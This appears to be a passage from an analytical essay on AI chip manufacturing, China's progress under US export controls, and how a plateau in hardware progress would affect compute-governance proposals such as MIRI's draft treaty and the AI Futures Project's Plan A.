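| 2 nm | 3 (TSMC, Samsung, Intel) | About 1 year |

These counts are rough. The OECD's *The chip landscape* finds that one leading database of fabs leaves out the 4, 5, 7 and 14 nm processes that Samsung advertises. It also warns that China probably has more capacity than the databases show.

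Still, far fewer companies have taken up 7 nm in eight years than took up 130 nm in ten. Of the six that made 28 nm chips, only TSMC, Samsung and SMIC went on to 7 nm. IBM gave up its fabs, and the finest process GlobalFoundries lists is 12 nm. GlobalFoundries' chief executive estimated in 2017 that a 7 nm fab would cost $10–12 billion. GlobalFoundries and UMC are now spending on more capacity at 22 nm and above, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC*. So cost and know-how have kept the number of 7 nm chipmakers low, even though the leaders moved on to finer processes years ago.

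Chipmaking is concentrated in a few countries, even where many companies do it. China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States have nearly 90% of the world's capacity across all nodes, according to the OECD. *The Chip Landscape* (2025), a summary of the same data, counts 181 chipmaking companies in China and 155 in Japan. Old technology has spread widely among companies in countries that already had a chip industry, but much less to new countries.

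More countries might make advanced chips in a plateau than this history suggests, because the frontier has never stopped moving. A company that built a 7 nm fab in 2024 would have been competing with 3 nm chips. In a plateau, a new leading fab would stay as good as any other, but it would have to compete with older fabs that had already paid for themselves. That would deter ordinary companies, but it might not deter a government that wanted its own supply. A leading fab costs about as much as the Manhattan Project did, adjusted for inflation, and several countries have paid for nuclear weapons.

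Not everyone agrees on why so few companies are left. The American Economic Liberties Project (2024), which campaigns against monopolies, blames mergers and government policy more than economies of scale. It points out that advanced memory chips are about as hard to make as processors, yet the market for them is intensely competitive. However, three companies supply nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, so a leading-edge market can be competitive with only a few makers.

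Continued progress also gives followers some chances to catch up that a plateau would take away. ICLE, a law and economics centre, argues that each new node gives laggards a new chance to overtake the leader. This helps companies that can buy the latest machines, such as Samsung and Intel, but not China's chipmakers, which can't buy them.

### What China can make in late 2026

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has no access to EUV lithography. The US government began pressing the Netherlands to block sales of the machines to China in 2018, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to print finer patterns. This is slower and leaves more room for error.

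SMIC has done better than many people expected. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip for *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* and found that SMIC's newest process, N+3, matches the density of TSMC's N6, a variant of 7 nm. Epoch AI estimates N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. It expects SMIC to stay at the equivalent of 5–7 nm until at least 2030.

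Yield, the share of chips that work, is a bigger problem for AI than for phones, because AI chips are larger. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the yield is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the chip. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work, at 137 square millimetres each. The same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips working. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) also expects low yields and doesn't consider N+3 viable for data centre chips.

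Huawei has responded by making its AI chips from smaller pieces of silicon. A plateau would also help, because engineers reduce defects by running the same process for years. If they cut defects by three quarters, the yield of the 800-square-millimetre chip would rise from 12% to 59%, and the same fab would make nearly five times as many working chips.

For now, Huawei is far behind Nvidia. Its most powerful AI chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia would therefore make about four times as many chips, each nearly seven times as powerful on average.

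Even Huawei's 1.5 million chips depend on supplies that won't last. China's own high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 of them. Half use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest use foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before American controls took effect or smuggled in later. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

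Satellite images show the same gap in data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They estimated how much power four buildings could use from the cooling equipment on their roofs, then worked out which Huawei chips were on sale when each building opened. They estimated that the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

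The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Those chips would have the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, so the site would only match Horinger.

### When could China make its own EUV machines?

China has a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), which cites Reuters, its builders completed it in early 2025. The machine could generate EUV light but hadn't yet produced a working chip. The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

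A prototype that makes working chips is still far from a machine that a fab can run all day. In October 2026 the Shanghai company Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. The company says that 90% of the components are Chinese (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*) and promises a commercial version within three to five years. But the light source is only one part of the machine, and this one performs far below what chipmakers need. Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, says that China announced an older type of lithography machine a few years ago, but he has not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

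Chinese companies have since started to produce advanced DUV machines (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). They make only five a year, compared with 130 at ASML, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. China is much stronger in the machines that etch patterns into silicon and deposit new layers on it.

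Huawei also plans to stack two layers of circuits, which doesn't need EUV. By 2031, it wants a chip made this way with 5 nm-class technology to have as many transistors per square millimetre as a 1.4 nm chip. Epoch AI notes that such a chip would still use more energy and cost more than a real 1.4 nm one. Huawei has started with phone chips, and its first stacked AI chip should arrive in 2030. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding equipment needed, so stacking could be China's quickest way to catch up if the leaders stopped advancing.

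### Why export controls need a moving frontier

American export controls work partly because they slow China down and partly because the leading chipmakers keep improving. In ITIF (2024), the analyst Dan Hutcheson says Chinese chipmakers were still two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. They had improved a great deal over that time, but so had everyone else.

If a follower is L years behind and the leaders' price-performance grows by a factor of g each year, a dollar buys g^L times as much computing from the leaders as from the follower. If the leaders stop and the follower keeps its old pace, the gap shrinks to g^(L − t) after t years and closes after L years. Epoch AI puts Huawei three to four years behind. With L = 3.5 and the 1.4-fold yearly growth in the worked example, the gap is 3.2-fold. Epoch AI's own comparison gives 3.4-fold, assuming that Huawei's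 chip costs $20,000. On this arithmetic, the gap stays at 3.2-fold for as long as the leaders advance and closes three and a half years after they stop.

Actually catching up would take longer, because SMIC can't keep its pace without better machines. If chip progress stopped today, export controls would probably still matter after five years. By the end of 2031, Huawei might match the speed of today's best chips by using larger packages and stacked circuits. Its chips would use more power, though China's abundant energy would make that less of a handicap. China would also make fewer of them. In one optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia would still make about seven times as much computing power as Huawei in 2030, even if Nvidia's output had not grown since 2028.

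After fifteen years of a plateau, export controls would probably keep little chipmaking technology from China. The experts doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade, but it would have had five more years, and its fabs would have spent all fifteen improving the same processes. This is a guess, since ASML needed decades, but ASML also had to find out whether EUV lithography would work at all. If physical limits cause the plateau in the 2030s, the fifteen years would end around 2050.

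A plateau would also make each sale of chips weaken export controls more. The United States can now let China buy chips that are a generation or two old while keeping the best ones from it. Even so, the Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's older H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. In a plateau, the chips for sale would remain as good as any in the world.

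Export controls might speed up China's chip industry. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* notes that cutting Chinese companies off from foreign suppliers gives them a reason to build their own. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) replies that China was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls and still hasn't caught up. That reply is stronger while the leading chipmakers keep improving. A country that had already built a domestic industry would benefit from it most if they stopped.

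### Would parity make an agreement easier?

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, wants the United States to keep its lead. It thinks tighter controls could secure a 12-to-24-month lead in AI, and that safety talks with China go best when that lead is large. It expects that if the two countries were level, companies would release models with fewer precautions and governments would hesitate over safety rules for fear of falling behind. On this view, a plateau would be harmful because it would slowly bring about the close race that the controls are meant to prevent.

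Parity could also make the two sides more willing to accept limits. When one country is ahead, it gives up more by accepting a limit, and the other may suspect that the limit is meant to keep it behind. During a plateau, neither could expect to win through better chips. But parity in chipmaking would take perhaps fifteen years to reach, and in the worked example the cost of a training run falls by a factor of a thousand in 6.3 years even if chips stop improving. If algorithms keep improving at that rate, an agreement made only after parity would come too late to keep today's dangerous abilities scarce.

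An agreement would be easier to break if more countries made advanced chips. If each member independently had a 2% chance of leaving each year, an agreement among four countries would have a 45% chance of keeping all its members for ten years, compared with 20% for eight countries. A cap on AI chip output would already need the consent of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China. If China caught up, that wouldn't add a member, but it would give China more to gain from leaving.

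Other countries would most likely start making advanced chips by buying the machines. Today a country that wants to make leading-edge chips efficiently has to buy EUV machines from ASML, so the Dutch government can block the sale. If a Chinese company offered comparable machines, a Dutch refusal would no longer be enough to stop a buyer, and any government with about $20 billion and several years to train engineers could try to build a fab. The Chinese government would then have as much reason as the US government to keep such machines from third countries, if it cared more about limiting AI than about the sales.

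## What restrictions would still be needed, and how intrusive would they be?

Even if hardware stopped improving, governments would have to keep track of AI chips, inspect the buildings that hold them and limit what people do with them. As long as a dangerous system required a data centre, these rules would mostly affect chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers. They would reach ordinary people once a few cheap machines were enough. A plateau would postpone that by keeping powerful machines expensive and power-hungry, but better algorithms would still reduce the hardware needed. Governments would therefore have to restrict research as well, or make the rules on hardware stricter every year.

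Two groups have worked out in detail what the rules might look like. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop AI from becoming more capable, for decades if necessary. The AI Futures Project wants it to advance at a pace that governments control.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published MIRI's draft of an international agreement, which the United States and China would lead. Its rules for a training run depend on the run's size.

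| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only methods from an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and agree in writing. The ban would cover runs as large as some that companies have already completed, such as the one for DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires. Among the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), four set a limit, and two of those would ban only runs above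 10²⁷ FLOP.

Rules on chips would back up the limits on training. Within 120 days, owners would have to move any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. Owners would keep ownership of their chips and use them over the internet, as cloud customers do now. Inspectors would watch the chips through tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use and rerun some declared jobs to check that the results match. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Officials would also track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility.

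If one country suspected another of hiding a site, it could ask for an inspection at 24 hours' notice. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these a year. The agreement's governing council, at first only the United States and China, would have to approve each one unanimously, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. That is a serious gap in an agreement meant for countries that don't trust each other. Both would still have their intelligence services, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers.

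The draft's ban on research would intrude most on individuals. It would cover better training methods and ways to spread training over many small sites. It would also cover the design of better AI chips, so the agreement would deliberately create a hardware plateau. Inspectors would interview researchers and monitor where they worked. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on their data centres.

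### How long would 16 chips take?

The cap of 16 H100s is meant to make a large secret training run impossibly slow. Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times MIRI's limit and about 25 times the size of GPT-4's. An H100 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 50% utilisation, 16 of them perform

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second,

so the run would take 6.3 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,000 years. With 8-bit numbers it would take about 1,000. The same chips could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in a week and one of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, according to Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit numbers. People could therefore do runs of the monitored size in secret, but would find it hard to do banned ones.

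Better algorithms shorten the 2,000 years considerably. Someone who wanted to finish as soon as possible would wait for better methods before starting. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a run that starts t years from now finishes t + 2,000/gᵗ years from now, which is soonest when gᵗ = 2,000 × ln g.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Best time to start | Length of the run | Finished after |
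|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | 2,000 years | 2,000 years |
| 1.57-fold (small experiments) | 15.1 years | 2.2 years | 17.3 years |
| 3-fold (the worked example) | 7.0 years | 0.9 years | 7.9 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's 2026 best guess) | 3.7 years | 0.4 years | 4.1 years |

The result would match only what 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can achieve today, and the owner would need to know the new methods. But unless the research ban works, the cap protects against a fixed level of ability for years rather than centuries.

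Lowering the cap would help only briefly. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible revision, which would halve the cap. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that would offset less than eight months of progress. To keep the same margin of safety, governments would have to lower the cap to about one H100 after two and a half years and to a fifteenth of an H100 after five, a limit low enough to cover ordinary gaming cards. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

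Better chips wouldn't shorten the 2,000 years, because the cap applies to total computing power, not the number of chips. But more people would own a machine that powerful. With price-performance rising 1.4-fold a year, the $500,000 machine would cost $93,000 after five years and $17,000 after ten. Many small businesses and some hobbyists would then have to hand over their computers. If hardware progress stopped, the cap would continue to affect mainly companies and universities.

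### Plan A's rules for chips

The AI Futures Project's Plan A regulates chips at each step from the factory to the data centre. Scott Alexander summarises the rules at Astral Codex Ten:

- Factories that make AI chips register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers do the same, and they need permission to resell chips.
- Data centres register and have to show that they are very secure against cyberattacks.
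- Data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they are running the code they say they are.
- Eventually, cryptographic software lets either the United States or China halt the chips at any time. Until the software is ready, the two governments use cruder off-switches.

Under Plan A, the two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together, so there is no permanent limit like MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies keep building data centres in the meantime. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, total compute under the plan grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

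A plateau would make that growth harder to supervise in one respect, because inspectors would have more chips to check. If compute grew 100-fold in three years while chips improved 1.4-fold a year, companies would need about 36 times as many chips as at the start. If chips stopped improving, companies would need 100 times as many. But the extra chips would also need more buildings and electricity, which are hard to hide.

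Plan A would cover phones and home computers only if their total computing power were on course to reach about twice today's level. Governments would then limit production through tradable permits, have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or do both. Redesigned chips would need no production limit.

### Which rules would have to get stricter?

Better algorithms and better chips put pressure on different parts of the two regimes. A hardware plateau would remove the pressures in the last column of this table, but not those in the middle column.

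| Rule | Effect of better algorithms | Effect of better chips |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | The limit has to fall | The limit can stay, but fewer chips are enough to break it |
| MIRI's cap of 16 H100-equivalents | The cap has to fall | The cap can stay, but it covers cheaper and more common machines |
| MIRI's ban on research | It has to cover each promising new approach to AI | It may have to cover consumer chips that become good at training |
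| Plan A's registers and inspections | They have to cover smaller buyers and sites | They have to cover more kinds of chip |
| Plan A's limit on consumer devices | It has to take effect before total computing power doubles | It takes effect earlier |

If hardware stopped improving, governments could write a list of controlled chips once and keep it. They could also leave consumer devices unregulated for longer, because total computing power would grow only when factories made more devices. The limits on training compute would still have to fall as algorithms became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, then after 6.3 years a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a present-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in the two most permissive proposals.

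Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by dividing enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of chips in monitored facilities, getting new chips into those facilities, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the first two to remain feasible as violations require less compute. Finding hidden chips gets much harder, because a small site looks like any other building.

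### What inspectors can see from outside

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, so its large cooling towers would look odd next to it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every one below.

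Electricity records have the same weakness. The world has roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 H100s. To find sites that small, governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and searches, which affect far more people than satellite images do.

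A plateau in energy efficiency would help a good deal with detecting data centers by satellite. If efficiency kept improving by 30–40% a year, a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would need only 2–3 megawatts after five years, well below the level at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. If efficiency stopped improving, the site would still need 10 megawatts.

### Are the verification tools ready?

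Inspectors could start work now, but most controls that would be built into chips don't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 tools for monitoring chips, checking how people use them and enforcing limits.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspections, electricity monitoring, cloud companies' billing records, export controls |
| Needs engineering | A register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers, location checks |
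| Needs research | Counters that measure a chip's total FLOP, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches inside chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments have given cryptographic approval |

The tools that an international treaty needs most are the least mature. Some of the others are cheap, such as checking where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A few dozen servers could cover the world, and setting them up and running them for several years would cost less than $1 million.

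Programs that recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic have been right 95% of the time, across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested them against owners who try to disguise training. Nvidia's H100 can already produce a signed record of the software it runs, but the feature works only for single chips, and a large training run uses thousands.

An off-switch could take up very little of a chip. One design scatters thousands of small circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each circuit has an allowance that falls as the chip works, and a regulator has to renew it with a cryptographic licence. When the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks part of the chip's logic. Ten thousand of these circuits would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. But Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight limit, because the circuits would also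 need protection from attackers who measure their power use or disturb their voltage.

Attackers with a government's resources could probably defeat these controls on a single chip, but altering thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. Ansari worries more that a government could insert a hidden flaw into the chips during design or manufacture. The paper recommends controls that reveal tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because unbreakable controls aren't realistic.

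*Introducing Plan A* is more optimistic and puts the technology for monitoring data centres one to two years away. That is plausible for cameras, power meters and other equipment that technicians can install around existing chips, but much too short for controls that designers have to build into new chips. Alexander has also recommended grants to organisations developing the technology.

### Why built-in controls would arrive slowly

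Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop reliable counters and off-switches, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. That makes five and a half to eight years. In the worked example, the price of a training run falls to a thousandth of its original level in 6.3 years even if chips stop improving, so the controls might arrive too late for the systems that are dangerous today.

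The delay after development comes from old chips, which keep working without the new controls. How long they matter depends on how fast the total stock of computing power grows. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, the old chips make up 16% of the stock after two years and less than 3% after four. If chip designs instead stopped improving and owners replaced only the tenth of their chips that fail each year, two thirds of the stock would still lack the controls after four years. A plateau could therefore delay the spread of built-in controls, because it removes the usual reason to replace old chips.

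Growth doesn't make the old chips disappear either, so Scher and colleagues propose putting them in monitored buildings. They also think engineers could add controls to existing chips within one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

### Would this amount to a surveillance state?

Some critics have called Plan A's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that they resemble US regulation of controlled medicines, such as the anxiety drug Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can search. Doctors and patients find the system very annoying, and it sometimes contributes to shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14, and most people never notice the rules.

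Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden, and might raise chip prices by a few percent. By his figures, the price of computing power falls 30% a year, so ordinary progress would cancel a 5% increase in less than two months. If hardware stopped improving, the increase would last, but it would still be small.

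The comparison is fair as long as the rules cover only factories, large buyers and data centres. Governments already inspect private companies closely. Scher and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without an inspector present. But Plan A would let China halt American data centres, a power no foreign government has over American pharmacies. Rules on AI would also have to get stricter every year if people kept finding ways to build it with more ordinary hardware, a problem that rules on medicines don't have.

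MIRI's agreement is harder to defend as ordinary regulation, because it would restrict what researchers may study and publish. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse it, but argue that racing ahead threatens liberty more, since a private company would probably build the first superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would control it. They suggest limiting officials' powers, making their work transparent and putting several countries in charge.

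### Locked computers

Oliver Habryka's suggestion of chips that run only approved code would affect owners more directly than a register. Under this technique, called code signing, a regulator or manufacturer adds a cryptographic signature to each approved program, and the chip runs only programs with a valid signature. Whoever holds the signing key decides which programs can run, so a government could also use the system to block software for other reasons, such as censorship.

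If governments required code signing only for expensive AI chips, few people would own one. An H100 costs about $31,000 by MIRI's figures. If chip speed per dollar kept improving 1.4-fold a year, the same speed would cost about $1,100 after ten years, and a rule that covered every chip as fast as an H100 would restrict many home computers to signed code. If chip progress plateaued, the rule could continue to apply only to expensive chips. Governments that wanted to avoid restricting home computers would therefore have a reason to prefer slower chip progress, although better algorithms might eventually make home computers dangerous anyway.

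Some researchers doubt that rules on computing power can remain narrow. Ansari cites an argument that AI compute is just ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would require total control over the world's computing infrastructure. That seems exaggerated for systems that need a large data centre, but less so for systems that can be trained on a few graphics cards. According to another paper Ansari cites, lowering compute limits far enough to stop small dangerous models would disrupt a lot of harmless work in universities and businesses.

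### Who would hold the off-switch?

Control over chips could also concentrate power. Ansari warns that large AI companies could influence regulators to keep out competitors, and that authoritarian governments could abuse centralised control over computing power. The few countries that make the best chips could threaten to switch off everyone else's. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency can't shut down a reactor remotely. Under one proposal, certain operations would need approval from most or all of a group of governments, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

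Alexander argues that Plan A would spread power more widely than the present race does. Companies would have to publish their research, so any other company with as much compute could build a comparable model. The AI Futures Project expects about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leader's compute in 2035. Alexander is less confident than the group. He points out that a government might adopt the plan's ban on new open-weight models, which concentrates power, without requiring companies to publish their research.

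A critic of the AI Futures Project complains that Plan A explains how governments would see all the compute but contains no procedure for deciding what to do with it. MIRI's draft assigns those decisions to a council in which the United States and China decide together and each has a veto. The council can add members later, but until then every other country would live under rules it had no vote on.

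### What American rules already require

The United States already has some of these controls. Alexander reports that the Trump administration introduced rules for chipmakers in January 2026, six months before Plan A appeared. Chipmakers have to:

- verify who their customers are, much as banks do, and show that the customers verify theirs
- certify that customers won't disclose the parameters of models trained on the chips without informing the US government
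- certify that the chips will be physically secure against theft, including at their customers' customers
- send chips to an independent laboratory, which confirms that they are no faster than reported.

According to Alexander, the rules were part of a decision to let China buy certain chips, which suggests they cover particular exports and not every chip sold in the United States. They don't limit the size of training runs, give foreign inspectors access to American data centres or let anyone halt chips remotely. Alexander uses them to argue that the public has accepted such controls without noticing. That may be so, but people would probably object more to a Chinese off-switch in an American data centre than to identity checks on foreign buyers.

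The 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union still imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari notes that both governments relied on companies' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

Ansari thinks regulators will eventually have to test what models can do as well as count computing operations, but Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.
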